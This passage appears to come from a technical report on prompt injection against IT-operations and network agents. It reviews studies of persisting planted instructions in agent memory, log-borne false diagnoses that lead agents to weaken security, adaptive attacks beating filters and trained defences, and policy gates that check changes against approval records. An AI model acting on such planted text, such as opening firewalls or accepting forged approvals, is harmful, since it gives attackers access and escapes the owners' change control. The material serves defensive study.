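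In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how long a planted instruction keeps working after an agent has saved it. They tested personal assistants that kept two files between sessions, a memory file and a list of scheduled tasks. The software added the memory file to the agent's instructions each session, and the agent carried out the scheduled tasks with no user present. The researchers planted an instruction once, for example in an email, then ran five later sessions with a fresh agent and no further action by the attacker.

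The researchers tested attacks on the task list 30 times on each of five models. The agent saved the planted task in 62 of the 150 tests. The saved task ran in the first later session in 55 of those 62 tests, and in the fifth session in 50. The researchers describe this as no measurable decay, and at most it is a slow decline. Models differed much more in how often they saved the task, from one test in 30 for GPT-5.4 to 28 in 30 for Qwen3-235B. When the researchers told three of the models that they could inspect and edit both files, none corrected or deleted anything.

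These rates are far above the 5% chance per reading in the earlier example of a planted note in the Leeds agent's memory. The difference makes sense, because whatever led a model to save an instruction will probably also lead it to follow that instruction later. The results come from personal assistants and cover only five later sessions, so they don't show how long such an instruction would last in a network team's agent. Planted text in the memory file also worked less reliably than planted tasks. GLM-5 saved the text in nine of 36 tests, but in each later session it acted on it in only four of those nine.

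### Two outages caused by settings

Google and Cloudflare have each published a detailed account of an outage that began with a single change. No LLM agent made either change, and neither company was under attack. The outages show how widely the effects of a changed setting can spread, but they are not evidence about how agents behave.

Google's outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorized and within its quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to Service Control that crashed if it met a blank field. No policy made that code run until about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, when a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied the change around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Ventrata, a company that relies on Google Cloud, reproduces Google's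 full report on the outage in its notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region, where so many restarting programs contacted the same database that they overloaded it. Google's status page was also down, so its first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it in the outage. A badly raised alert threshold would have left them just as uninformed. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records an incident of the highest severity at the company, which hosts software projects. It started five minutes after Google's policy change and lasted 2 hours and 56 minutes.

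Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 started with a change to database access rights. At 11:05 UTC, engineers who were tightening control over the database let users see details of some tables that had been hidden from them (Cloudflare, 2025). A program that queried the database every five minutes then got duplicate rows. It used the results to build a file for detecting automated traffic, which it sent to every machine in Cloudflare's network. The file grew past a limit in the software that handles customers' traffic, and the software failed.

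The first errors reached customers at 11:28. Only part of the database had the new access rights then, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence, and some engineers suspected an attack. They were confident of the real cause by 13:37, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

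Google needed about 10 of 160 minutes (6%) to find the cause, while Cloudflare needed 129 of the 182 minutes (71%) between the first errors and the main recovery. A quick way to undo changes would have helped Cloudflare little during those 129 minutes, because its engineers didn't yet know which change to undo.

An attacker's change could take much longer to find than either of these. Both companies knew within minutes that something was wrong because their services were failing, but someone who wants lasting access would choose a setting that leaves everything working. Few settings have such wide effects, though. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019, while a firewall rule on the Leeds router affects one store.

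### Comparing the classes

The ratings below are judgements based on how each kind of setting works, since nobody appears to have measured these differences across companies.

| Class | Reach | Ease of detection | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic routing | Everyone who uses the affected name or link | Easy if traffic stops, hard if the attacker passes it on | Easy to correct, though some traffic goes astray until old copies expire |
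| Access rights | Everything the right covers, and whatever the holder can get to from there | Hard, because nothing usually breaks | Easy to remove, hard to trace what the holder did |
| Monitoring thresholds | Every fault that the alert should report | Very hard, because the only symptom is a missing alert | Easy, but someone must look for the faults it hid |
| Physical devices | Usually one site | Easy if someone is there, hard if the site is empty or the fault is dormant | Easy for the setting, sometimes impossible for the physical damage |
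| Agent's own configuration | Every agent that shares it, in all later work | Hard, because the agents may go on doing their normal work as well | Fairly easy to restore, hard to trace what the agents did |

The agent's configuration is probably the most serious class, because an altered agent can make wrong changes in the other four. A company that finds a wrong DNS record can correct it and deal with the misdirected traffic. If it finds a planted line in its agents' shared instructions, it has to check every change those agents have made since the line appeared.

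## Filtering untrusted text and training models to resist it

Checking every change an altered agent has made is slow, so a company would rather stop planted text from influencing the agent at all. It can mark untrusted text so the model recognises it, scan the text for injections, train the model to rank instructions by their source, or remove outsiders' words before the model reads them. Nearly all of these defences act before the model chooses a tool, and none checks whether anyone approved the resulting change.

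Marking, scanning and training all depend on a model handling the wording correctly, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until the model fails. Removing the text avoids that problem, but this works much better for logs than for tickets or web pages.

### Marking text by its source

Spotlighting puts special delimiters around part of the text and tells the model how to treat what is inside. The retail chain's software could put a rare pair of symbols around every ticket reply, with a standing instruction that anything between them is information and never a command. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that marks the trusted text instead and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. The paper also tests prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text in case the model has lost track of it.

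Both methods add little overhead because they change only the text that the model receives. AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with tools, includes fixed attacks that succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these methods.

Delimiters mark the untrusted text, but the model may still follow instructions in it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after that text. One attack beat this defense by presenting the harmful action as a step the agent had to finish before it could do the user's task, so repeating the task gave the model no reason to refuse.

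Attackers can also forge statements about where text came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a paper from Google, describes a test in which one planted line defeated a simple check on the origin of text in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The check relied on the source stated in the tool's output. The attack stopped working once the software matched each result to the tool call that produced it.

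### Classifiers that scan for injections

A classifier checks each item before the agent reads it and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the software withholds the item. Many classifiers are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. A company can add one without changing the agent's model.

Filters fail when an injection looks like ordinary work, as in LogJack, where no filter caught more than one of the 32 planted fixes. Lowering the flagging threshold would catch more of them but would also withhold more genuine advice. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the Leeds agent's 1,000 daily items, it would raise ten false alarms a day. In the earlier example, an aimed injection arrives once every ten days, so staff would review about 100 harmless items for each real attack and would probably stop checking carefully.

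Some detectors use a hidden test instead. DataSentinel gives a model the suspect text along with an instruction to repeat a secret word. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has presumably diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's task with a harmless request to summarise in the second run. A tool call that appears in both runs was probably prompted by the tool output, since the second run didn't include the user's task. An attacker can evade MELON with text that triggers the harmful call only when the user's task is present.

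Shah and Kathrotia point out that a detector built on a language model also has to read the attacker's text, so an injection can target the detector.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model on conversations in which a low-ranking source contradicts a higher-ranking one. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to email a file. The training rewards the model for summarising the page without emailing the file. Because the training changes the model itself, the agent needs no extra software when it runs. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained in this general way.

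The ranking helps only if the model correctly identifies who is speaking, but Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh the role tags. Nasr and colleagues exploited the same weakness in StruQ, another trained defence, using an attacking model that learned to imitate system-level instructions. The attack succeeded in every case they tested.

Ranking instructions by source has another limit in operations work. It resolves conflicts between instructions, but a false diagnosis may not conflict with any of them. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix packet loss, and a ticket reply falsely says the known fix is to add a rule that opens the firewall. The agent could rank every source correctly and still add the rule, because doing so appears to carry out the engineer's request.

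### Testing against an attacker who adapts

The low scores for spotlighting and Meta SecAlign came from fixed attacks written before the test. In adaptive testing, the attacker revises the attack to target the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues describe a four-step loop: propose attack texts, score how well each works, select the most promising, and use them to update the next proposals. They ran it with several automated methods and with human attackers.

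They tested 12 defences, some of which guard against users who try to misuse a model themselves. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The results for defences against prompt injection were:

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
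| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. On some of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while every scenario was beaten by at least one person. Combining several classifiers didn't stop the attacks either.

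The tests favoured the attackers, who received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt and had plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues defend this by arguing that a test should establish whether a defence can fail, regardless of the effort needed. A company also cares about the effort, and few outsiders would see the score that its filter gave their email. But several of these classifiers are public, so an attacker can run a copy and see its scores. The tests also used different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of the group.

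In May 2026, *WARD* reported a partial retest, with adaptive attacks on PromptGuard, DataSentinel and a newer detector called PromptArmor, using 1,700 samples from 13 datasets. Attacks on PromptGuard succeeded about 92% of the time on average. The paper proposes a rival detector, so its authors had a reason to want the older ones to do badly, but the figure agrees with the 2025 result. Nobody appears to have rerun all 12 defences on 2026 models.

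### The "AI Oops" experiments

The most relevant study for operational agents is *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026). AIOps means AI for IT operations. The attacker in the study knows nothing about the company's internal systems and can use only its public website.

Applications usually log an error together with the value that caused it, such as a username that doesn't exist. The researchers built a tool that explores a website and sends requests likely to fail, with attack text in the fields that the application might log. A burst of failures can also trigger an alert that starts the agent that reads the logs, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for an analyst to ask for a review, as the Ghostjacking attacker did.

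The planted text gives a false cause for the errors and a matching remedy, without telling the agent to abandon its task. The researchers call this "adversarial reward-hacking" because the agent is looking for a solution and the text provides an easy one.

The tests covered two agent designs from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for IT operations. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Flash adds workflow supervision and lessons from past failures. Each ran on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1. The agents managed three sample applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site. In each trial, the attacker tried to get the agent to add an untrusted software source, downgrade a program to a version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. Five runs of each combination of design, model, application and attack goal made 180 trials.

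The attack succeeded in 90% of trials, with rates of 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel site. GPT-4o accepted the false remedy in 96% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 84%, while success rates for the two agent designs differed by only two percentage points. Attacks aimed at downgrading software succeeded slightly more often than those with other goals, perhaps because engineers do fix some faults that way.

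The hotel site was hardest to attack because outsiders could influence only its records of requested web addresses, and encoding those addresses garbled the attack text. On the shop, only 5.5% of the requests left attack text anywhere in the telemetry, compared with 75% on the social network. The attack on the shop still nearly always worked, because the agent needs to read only one tainted record for it to succeed.

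In a smaller test, the agent ran on a schedule without any alert. The researchers used Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted best, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

Pasquini and colleagues tried ten ordinary prompt injections, mostly orders to ignore previous instructions or play a role, on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in over half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. This fits the limit on ranking instructions, since the model rejected open attempts to take over its task but accepted a false fact that seemed to help with it.

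Detectors did little better. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every attack, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None flagged any clean text.

The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and added it to the attacker's explanation, so a human reviewer would have seen an accurate detail that an outsider could not easily have known.

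A trial counted as a successful attack if another model judged that the agent's remedy matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of these verdicts by hand and found no errors. The 90% therefore measures how often the agent chose the wrong repair, and a company whose engineers apply the repairs themselves could still catch some of these mistakes. The models are also old, since the first version of the paper dates from August 2025. Newer models may well do better, as GPT-4.1 did compared with GPT-4o.

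### Removing outsiders' words from telemetry

The same researchers built a defence called AIOpsShield, which replaces the parts of a log that outsiders can write. Before deploying the agent, the company runs the attack tool on its own application with a harmless unique marker in place of the attack text. Outsiders can write to any telemetry field where the marker then appears. An LLM writes a pattern that splits each affected kind of log entry into its fields, and the software labels the fields outsiders can write as untrusted.

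When the agent later asks for logs, AIOpsShield matches each entry against these patterns and changes the untrusted values. For a value $v$, the agent receives

$$v' = \begin{cases} v & \text{if the field is trusted} \\ a(v) & \text{if an outsider can write in the field} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ gives each different value its own label, so that $a(v) = a(w)$ only when $v = w$. If a device with a sentence for a name connects to the Leeds router, the agent receives a name such as DEVICE-12. It can still tell that DEVICE-12 reconnected 400 times overnight, because the label stays the same. It can't read the sentence. Engineers can still open the original log.

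The setup produced 84 patterns for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

This works because a program writes its logs from a limited set of message formats that the company can list in advance. In the message "User ___ is not registered", the program supplies everything except the blank, and the agent can usually diagnose the fault without knowing what filled it. A web page can't be separated this way, because its author writes all of the text and the agent needs to read that text. A ticket is closer to a web page than to a log, so AIOpsShield would clean the device names in the Leeds router's log but could do little to clean a reply from the card-terminal firm. Error reports like Sentry's are an awkward middle case, because they have a fixed structure but the message inside is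 often what the developer needs.

When untrusted text is blanked out, the agent loses any useful information it contained. If a search page crashes only when a customer's name contains an apostrophe, the agent will see that some searches crash but not what they have in common. Giving the agent simple facts about the hidden value, such as its length and whether it contains punctuation, might recover some of this information without letting any sentences through.

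Pasquini and colleagues found that AIOpsShield caused almost no loss of performance. Flash with GPT-4.1 solved 18 of 36 benchmark runs without it and 17 with it. But the test was fairly easy for the defence. The 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. Five of the tasks also couldn't reveal a loss, because the agent failed every run of them even without AIOpsShield.

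The security test also has a gap, because the researchers reran their original attacks without adapting them to AIOpsShield. An adaptive attacker would look for a type of log message that the setup missed, or a value that stops a pattern from matching. The researchers acknowledge that their automatic patterns carry no guarantee and suggest checking them by hand. A software update that adds a new error message could also create a vulnerability until someone repeats the setup. A stricter version could withhold every entry that matches no known format, but this would hide some genuine faults.

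Even so, pattern-based replacement is harder to attack than a classifier. Persuasive wording doesn't help if the software replaces all of it, so the attacker has to find a mistake in the patterns. The company can find and fix such mistakes, and it has the advantage of knowing its own source code.

### The laboratories' claims about trained resistance

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that training has made their newest models much harder to hijack. OpenAI says it used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust to prompt injections". The attacking model improves as the defending model does, so the defender doesn't just memorise a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues had argued for such training because, in image recognition, models had gained meaningful resistance only from attacks generated during training. OpenAI adds that GPT-Red has had less practice with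 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. "Highly robust" is also vague, and in the 15-attempt results from Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, attacks succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

Google's researchers say that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan built the competition with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. The organisers also give each laboratory the attacks that worked on its models (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). A low success rate for old attacks may therefore partly reflect fixes for known weaknesses.

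The best evidence against relying on those scores comes from Google itself. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., November 2026) tested seven models against a group of 16 cooperating AI attackers. The attackers shared notes and their best results, and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, ran the group.

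| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The planted instructions in these scenarios asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task. The researchers chose them because a model may refuse an obviously harmful request for reasons unrelated to who made it. Such requests are a good test for operational agents, because a firewall rule or a DNS edit is an ordinary action that becomes harmful only because nobody approved it. The use of harmless requests may also explain why Argon does so well in the Gray Swan competition, where the attacks aim at plainly harmful results, but still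 fails on a third of these scenarios.

Better models also make better attackers. Argon resisted every scenario for 150 attempts when older Gemini models ran the attack, but 87% of them when it attacked itself. In another test, the attackers could save methods that had worked and reuse them on later scenarios, which cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 35% to 5%.

Google switched off the filters that normally surround its models for the main tests. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with the filters on, giving a weaker attacker 25 attempts at each scenario. The attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The filters may partly explain this result, but the test also allowed far fewer attempts than the main tests and used different goals. The researchers conclude that defences should not rely on training the model alone.

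### Whether a low success rate is enough

One can reasonably argue that falling success rates make the risk manageable. In the public competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. All else being equal, choosing Claude over Gemini would prevent about 94% of successful attacks. Each failed attempt on a live system also takes the attacker time and may alert somebody. Many attackers will send the same text to thousands of companies and move on, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against such attacks. Companies already tolerate a similar risk from staff who occasionally click on fraudulent links.

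The opposing argument is that a determined attacker needs only one success. If the competitors had divided their 272,000 attempts evenly among the 13 models, that 0.5% success rate would still have meant about 100 successful attacks on Opus 4.5. Some methods worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours tested and on several families of models, so an attacker who finds one such method can use it against many targets. The competitors also had to hide the attack from the user, so users may not notice a successful one.

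Whether the possibility of one successful attack makes a defence inadequate depends on how much work that success requires, since somebody could in theory guess any password. Guessing a long random password would take more computing than anyone has, and a wrong guess doesn't improve the next one, whereas an attacker who revises an injection learns from failure. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence that falls to a day's work on a cluster of ordinary processors doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

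The attacker may also have several acceptable targets. Suppose that any of five changes to the Leeds router would let an attacker in, and that the agent resists each attempt 66% of the time, as Argon did in Google's scenarios. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.66^5$, or about 87%. They are probably not independent, but even if they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 34%.

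The two sides disagree less if they consider how much damage one successful attack can do. For an agent that only writes reports, halving the attack success rate roughly halves the number of wrong reports, and a company could sensibly accept the rest. For an agent that can open the firewall, a single successful attack may give the attacker lasting access, even if thousands of others failed. A resistant model and clean logs are still worth having there, because they stop careless attackers and make skilled ones work harder, but they do not justify letting the Leeds agent change the firewall without any further check.

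## Checking each change against an approval record

A policy gate is a further check that planted text can't override. It is ordinary code between the model and the router that, before each write call runs, compares the call with what somebody in authority has approved. Text that describes an approval doesn't count as one. For example, someone may write in a ticket reply, perhaps truthfully, that the network manager has agreed to a new firewall rule. But the approval is an entry in the company's change records, which nobody can add by replying to a ticket.

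Unlike the access rules that let the Ghostjacking DNS edit through, the gate also considers the new value and whether anyone approved it.

### The gate as an algorithm

Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, built a gate for network changes that works as follows:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. The gate checks that the tool exists and that the call has the arguments it needs.
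3. A low-risk call, such as a log search, runs.
4. For a configuration change, the gate fetches the change record and tests whether the tool, the device and the patch (the exact new configuration) match it. It also tests whether the record's status is "approved", whether the approved time window is open, and whether the record has a change number.
5. If every test passes, the change runs. Otherwise the gate drops the call and runs a safe action instead. It prefers to fetch logs, then to read telemetry, search the runbook or open an incident ticket.

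For a proposed change $c$, a record $r$ and the current time $t$, the change runs only if

$$\text{tool}_c = \text{tool}_r \ \wedge\ \text{device}_c = \text{device}_r \ \wedge\ \text{patch}_c = \text{patch}_r \ \wedge\ \text{status}_r = \text{approved} \ \wedge\ t \in \text{window}_r \ \wedge\ \text{number}_r \neq \varnothing$$

The ticket doesn't appear anywhere in this condition. It can influence which change the model proposes, but not the record or the clock.

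In the Leeds example, the network manager has approved only a new packet size, for Tuesday night. On Monday afternoon an attacker replies to the ticket, claiming that the manager has approved a firewall rule and quoting the real change number. The agent accepts the claim and proposes the rule. On Tuesday night it proposes the new packet size.

| Test | Change record | Forged approval, Monday 15:00 | Genuine approval, Tuesday 22:15 |
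|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Apply configuration | Pass | Pass |
| Device | Leeds router | Pass | Pass |
| Patch | Packet size of 1,400 bytes | Fail (firewall rule) | Pass |
| Status | Approved | Pass | Pass |
| Time window | Tuesday, 22:00 to 23:00 | Fail | Pass |
| Change number | Present | Pass | Pass |
| Result | | The agent fetches logs | The change runs |

If the attacker's text doesn't take effect until Tuesday night, the change passes the time test, but the patch still doesn't match. This case was the hardest of the three earlier test cases to detect. Quoting the real number doesn't help the attacker, because it can authorize only the change the manager wanted.

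The comparison is easy for the Leeds agent, which has one tool for changing the router. It would be harder for the general "execute" tool in the Ghostjacking demonstration, because the gate would first have to work out what each call does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a fixed list of action types instead. The model picks an action from the list and, once the gate has allowed it, separate software turns it into an API call.

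### The NetInjectBench experiment

Shayoni and colleagues compared the gate with five other defences, and with no defence, on invented network-operations scenarios. In each scenario an operator gives the agent a task and one document, such as a ticket note, an alert, a log extract or a chat message. The agent then chooses a single tool call. The 130 scenarios are of four kinds:

- 40 have no attack.
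- 40 contain a blatant order, for example to ignore policy and apply a change at once.
- 40 contain a plausible false claim, such as a fake approval, a fake emergency or an invented runbook update.
- 10 involve a configuration change that the records show as approved.

Three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) each ran through the 80 attack scenarios, for a total of 240 attack instances. The six mock tools read telemetry, fetched logs, searched a runbook, queried the network's topology, opened an incident ticket or applied a configuration change, all without changing any real system.

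The main measure is the unsafe tool-action rate:

$$\text{UTAR} = \frac{\text{runs whose final action was unsafe}}{\text{completed runs}}$$

Applying a change without verified approval is unsafe, and so is querying the topology in scenarios where that would expose sensitive information. Only the final action counts, so a run is safe if a defence replaces an unsafe call with a log search.

| Defence | Blatant orders | False claims | All attacks | Useful final action |
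|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.50% | 97.50% | 82.50% | 16.67% |
| Safety prompt | 13.45% | 37.82% | 25.63% | 72.69% |
| Self-reminder | 10.83% | 32.50% | 21.67% | 75.00% |
| Spotlighting | 8.33% | 28.33% | 18.33% | 77.50% |
| Second model call as judge | 5.00% | 15.00% | 10.00% | 84.58% |
| Blocking the change tool | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% | 94.17% |
| Policy gate | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.17% |

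The safety prompt tells the model that documents are untrusted and that high-impact tools need verified approval. The self-reminder repeats the warning after the document, and spotlighting puts delimiters around the document. The judge is a second call to the same model, which receives the task and the proposed tool call but not the document or the approval record.

False claims worked better than blatant orders, as in LogJack. Without a defence, they succeeded almost every time. With any of the three prompts or the judge, they still succeeded about three times as often as the orders, presumably because the model could not check whether anyone had approved the change.

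The judge may be weaker than it appears in the table. It blocked only 15% of calls, so it lowered the unsafe rate by at most 15 percentage points. Since 10% of the final actions were still unsafe, at most about 25% of the calls it judged were unsafe, compared with 82.5% for the undefended agent. The model that proposed those calls was presumably already working under a safety prompt.

The models also differed more than the averages show. With spotlighting, Llama took an unsafe action in 1.25% of attacks and Mistral in 5%, but Qwen did so in 48.75%. With the judge, the rate was 28.75% for Qwen and zero for Llama. A company that tested either defense on Llama and then switched to Qwen would have badly underestimated its risk. With the gate, the rate was zero for all three models.

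### Why blocking the change tool fails

Blocking the configuration tool cut the unsafe rate to 5%, lower than any prompt achieved. But it also stopped all 30 runs of the approved changes across the three models, whereas the gate let them all through. Attack results alone would not show this difference.

Blocking the change tool did not stop the agent from exposing information about the internal network. The remaining 5% is 12 attack instances, and in all 12 the agent exposed this information by querying the topology. Blocking the tool was no better than having no defence against attacks that sought such information, because the agent never needed the tool to get it.

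The gate stopped those 12 queries too. Shayoni and colleagues attribute this to limits on sensitive reads, but they describe the gate's rule only for configuration changes. A company copying the design would have to decide who may query the topology and what record would prove that permission.

The gate also helped somewhat when there was no attacker. In the harmless scenarios, the undefended models took an unsafe action in 2 of 120 runs, while models with the gate took none.

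### What zero out of 240 means

Shayoni and colleagues give the gate's 0% an upper confidence bound of 1.58%. They use the Wilson method, which has a simple form when nothing has gone wrong in $n$ runs:

$$\text{upper bound} = \frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{1.96^2}{240 + 1.96^2} \approx 1.58\%$$

Here $z = 1.96$ is the standard value for 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were much above 1.58%, 240 clean runs would be unlikely, but a lower rate could easily produce them by chance.

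This alone would be weak reassurance. If each of the 25 aimed injections a year in the earlier example had a 1.58% chance of success, the chance of at least one unauthorized change would be about 33%. The runs also repeat the same attacks, as in LogJack, and counting each of the 80 scenarios once raises the upper bound on the success rate from 1.58% to about 4.6%.

But the main reason to trust the gate is its code, which refuses any configuration change without a valid approval record. No attack scenario had such a record, so the result followed from the design and could be predicted without running any model. The gate blocked 198 calls, the same as the number of unsafe actions that the undefended agents took. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* states as a general theorem that if the checking code is correct and every action passes through it, no model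 output can cause an action that the code refuses. The paper calls this an authorization guarantee, distinct from a guarantee about the model's behaviour.

The experiment is more informative about the gate's drawbacks, though its usefulness figure is generous. The arithmetic implies that all 198 substitute actions counted as useful. Fetching logs is a sensible first step in a task such as investigating packet loss, so counting it as useful is reasonable, but fetching them doesn't show that the agent would have solved the problem.

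Shayoni and colleagues also tested the gate's code directly for programming errors, which matter because the guarantee depends on the code being correct. They altered each of the ten approved changes in nine ways, such as a wrong device, an expired window, or a wrong device together with a wrong patch. The gate allowed the ten valid calls and refused all 90 altered ones.

The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than those most companies would choose, so the rates for the prompts and the judge may not hold for stronger models. The gate's rate of zero should still hold, because its rule doesn't depend on the model. The single-step design is a more serious limitation, because attacks such as Ghostjacking take several steps. A gate would treat later calls the same way, but an agent with more steps has more chances to find a route the gate doesn't cover. The scenarios are also synthetic,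 and their records are always tidy.

### Keeping the records and the routes secure

The result assumes that an attacker can't alter the change records. An experiment by Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, suggests what could happen if an attacker can. Xiao planted false warnings in documents to stop agents from doing legitimate work, and instructed the agents to check such warnings against the company's records. Forging labels that vouched for the warnings had little effect, and the three models (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) held back in 0% to 20% of 15 tasks. When Xiao altered the approval records, they held back in 93% to 100%. The models acted correctly given those records, and a gate would follow a false record just as they did.

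Outsiders may be able to change approval records more easily than a company expects. Many companies could keep tickets and change requests in the same product. If an incoming email can set a field in a change request, the Leeds attacker might write the approval directly. Planted text could also lead an agent that can edit change records to file a request and mark it as approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) sets a strict condition that would prevent this. It requires that nothing the agent controls, including its tools, its host machine, its chat with the user and any stored credentials, be able to forge or answer an approval.

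The gate also has to be the only way to make the change. If the Leeds agent has the router's password and a tool that runs commands, it can log in and add the firewall rule without calling the configuration tool. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for infrastructure agents, gives the credentials to the gate and none to the agent. He and Yu warn that a company must also find and restrict every other route, such as direct APIs, remote sessions and access that one agent inherits from another. Keys stolen in an attack like Agentjacking would provide another route.

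### Stale approvals and repeated use

A genuine approval record can still be out of date. Suppose the manager approves the packet size on Monday, and on Tuesday afternoon an engineer moves the Leeds link to a new provider that needs a different value. At 22:15 the change approved on Monday still passes all six tests, because none of them checks the router's current state.

*Loop Engineering* (2026), which deals with coding agents, ties each approval to a version of the thing that will change. The approval $r$ is valid only while

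$$\text{version}_r = H(\text{current state})$$

where $H$ gives the version now in place. Once anyone changes the Leeds configuration, the old approval lapses and somebody has to look again. The price is more frequent requests for approval, particularly on a busy router where unrelated edits would cancel it too.

The gate in *NetInjectBench* also has no rule against using an approval twice. Setting the same packet size again does no harm, but an approved restart could take the store offline repeatedly until the window closed. He and Yu make each permission single-use. In their tests, 32 simultaneous calls with one permission produced one change and 31 refusals. When the reply to a successful call was lost and the agent tried again, their gate refused the second attempt because it couldn't determine whether the first had worked.

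### Emergencies

When the Leeds link fails at three on a Sunday morning, the repair needs a change that nobody has requested. The gate allows the agent to fetch logs and open an incident ticket, but not to repair the link. *AGATE* (2026) refuses such a call when nobody is present and keeps it for an operator to review, so the store stays offline in the meantime. If the operator approves, the agent receives permission for that request only.

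If an agent can skip the approval check in an emergency and decides for itself what counts as one, an attacker only has to describe an emergency to bypass the check. The false claims in *NetInjectBench* include fake emergencies.

Some repairs are safer to approve in advance than others. The scheme in *Approve What, Exactly?* lets an approver leave a field open within stated limits, for a fixed number of uses and until an expiry date. The network manager could let the agent set the Leeds packet size anywhere between 1,300 and 1,500 bytes, up to three times before the end of the month. Planted text could then cause nothing worse than a badly chosen packet size. A standing permission to block any address would be much riskier, since an attacker could use it to cut off the store's card terminals.

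A fault may also make the change records unavailable. He and Yu's design permits no new changes while its store of permissions is unavailable, which they acknowledge as a drawback. Blocking changes is probably the right choice for firewall rules, but engineers would need a separate way to repair a network failure that was disabling the approval check.

### Approved changes that do harm

A gate only checks that a change matches an approval, so it does not stop an unwise change that was approved. He and Yu's gate refused a call when the only approval was a forged one in a tool's output, and it refused calls that altered the device or the values after approval. But when a deliberately lax policy allowed an undesirable action, the gate found the permission valid and carried out the action. Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 began with a change that its engineers meant to make, so a gate would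 presumably have allowed that too.

Two approvals that are sound individually can also cause harm together. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three machines and needs at least two. One agent has approval to take the first machine out of service, and another has approval to remove the second. Each call matches its own approval record, but the service fails if both run. He and Yu's current design doesn't prevent this. Bilal and colleagues note more generally that a sound gate guarantees only the policies and conditions written into it, so anything the model of the network leaves out can still go wrong.

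Planted text that gives a false diagnosis can also lead an agent to file a neat change request for the wrong repair. Once a busy manager accepts the request, the approval record is genuine.

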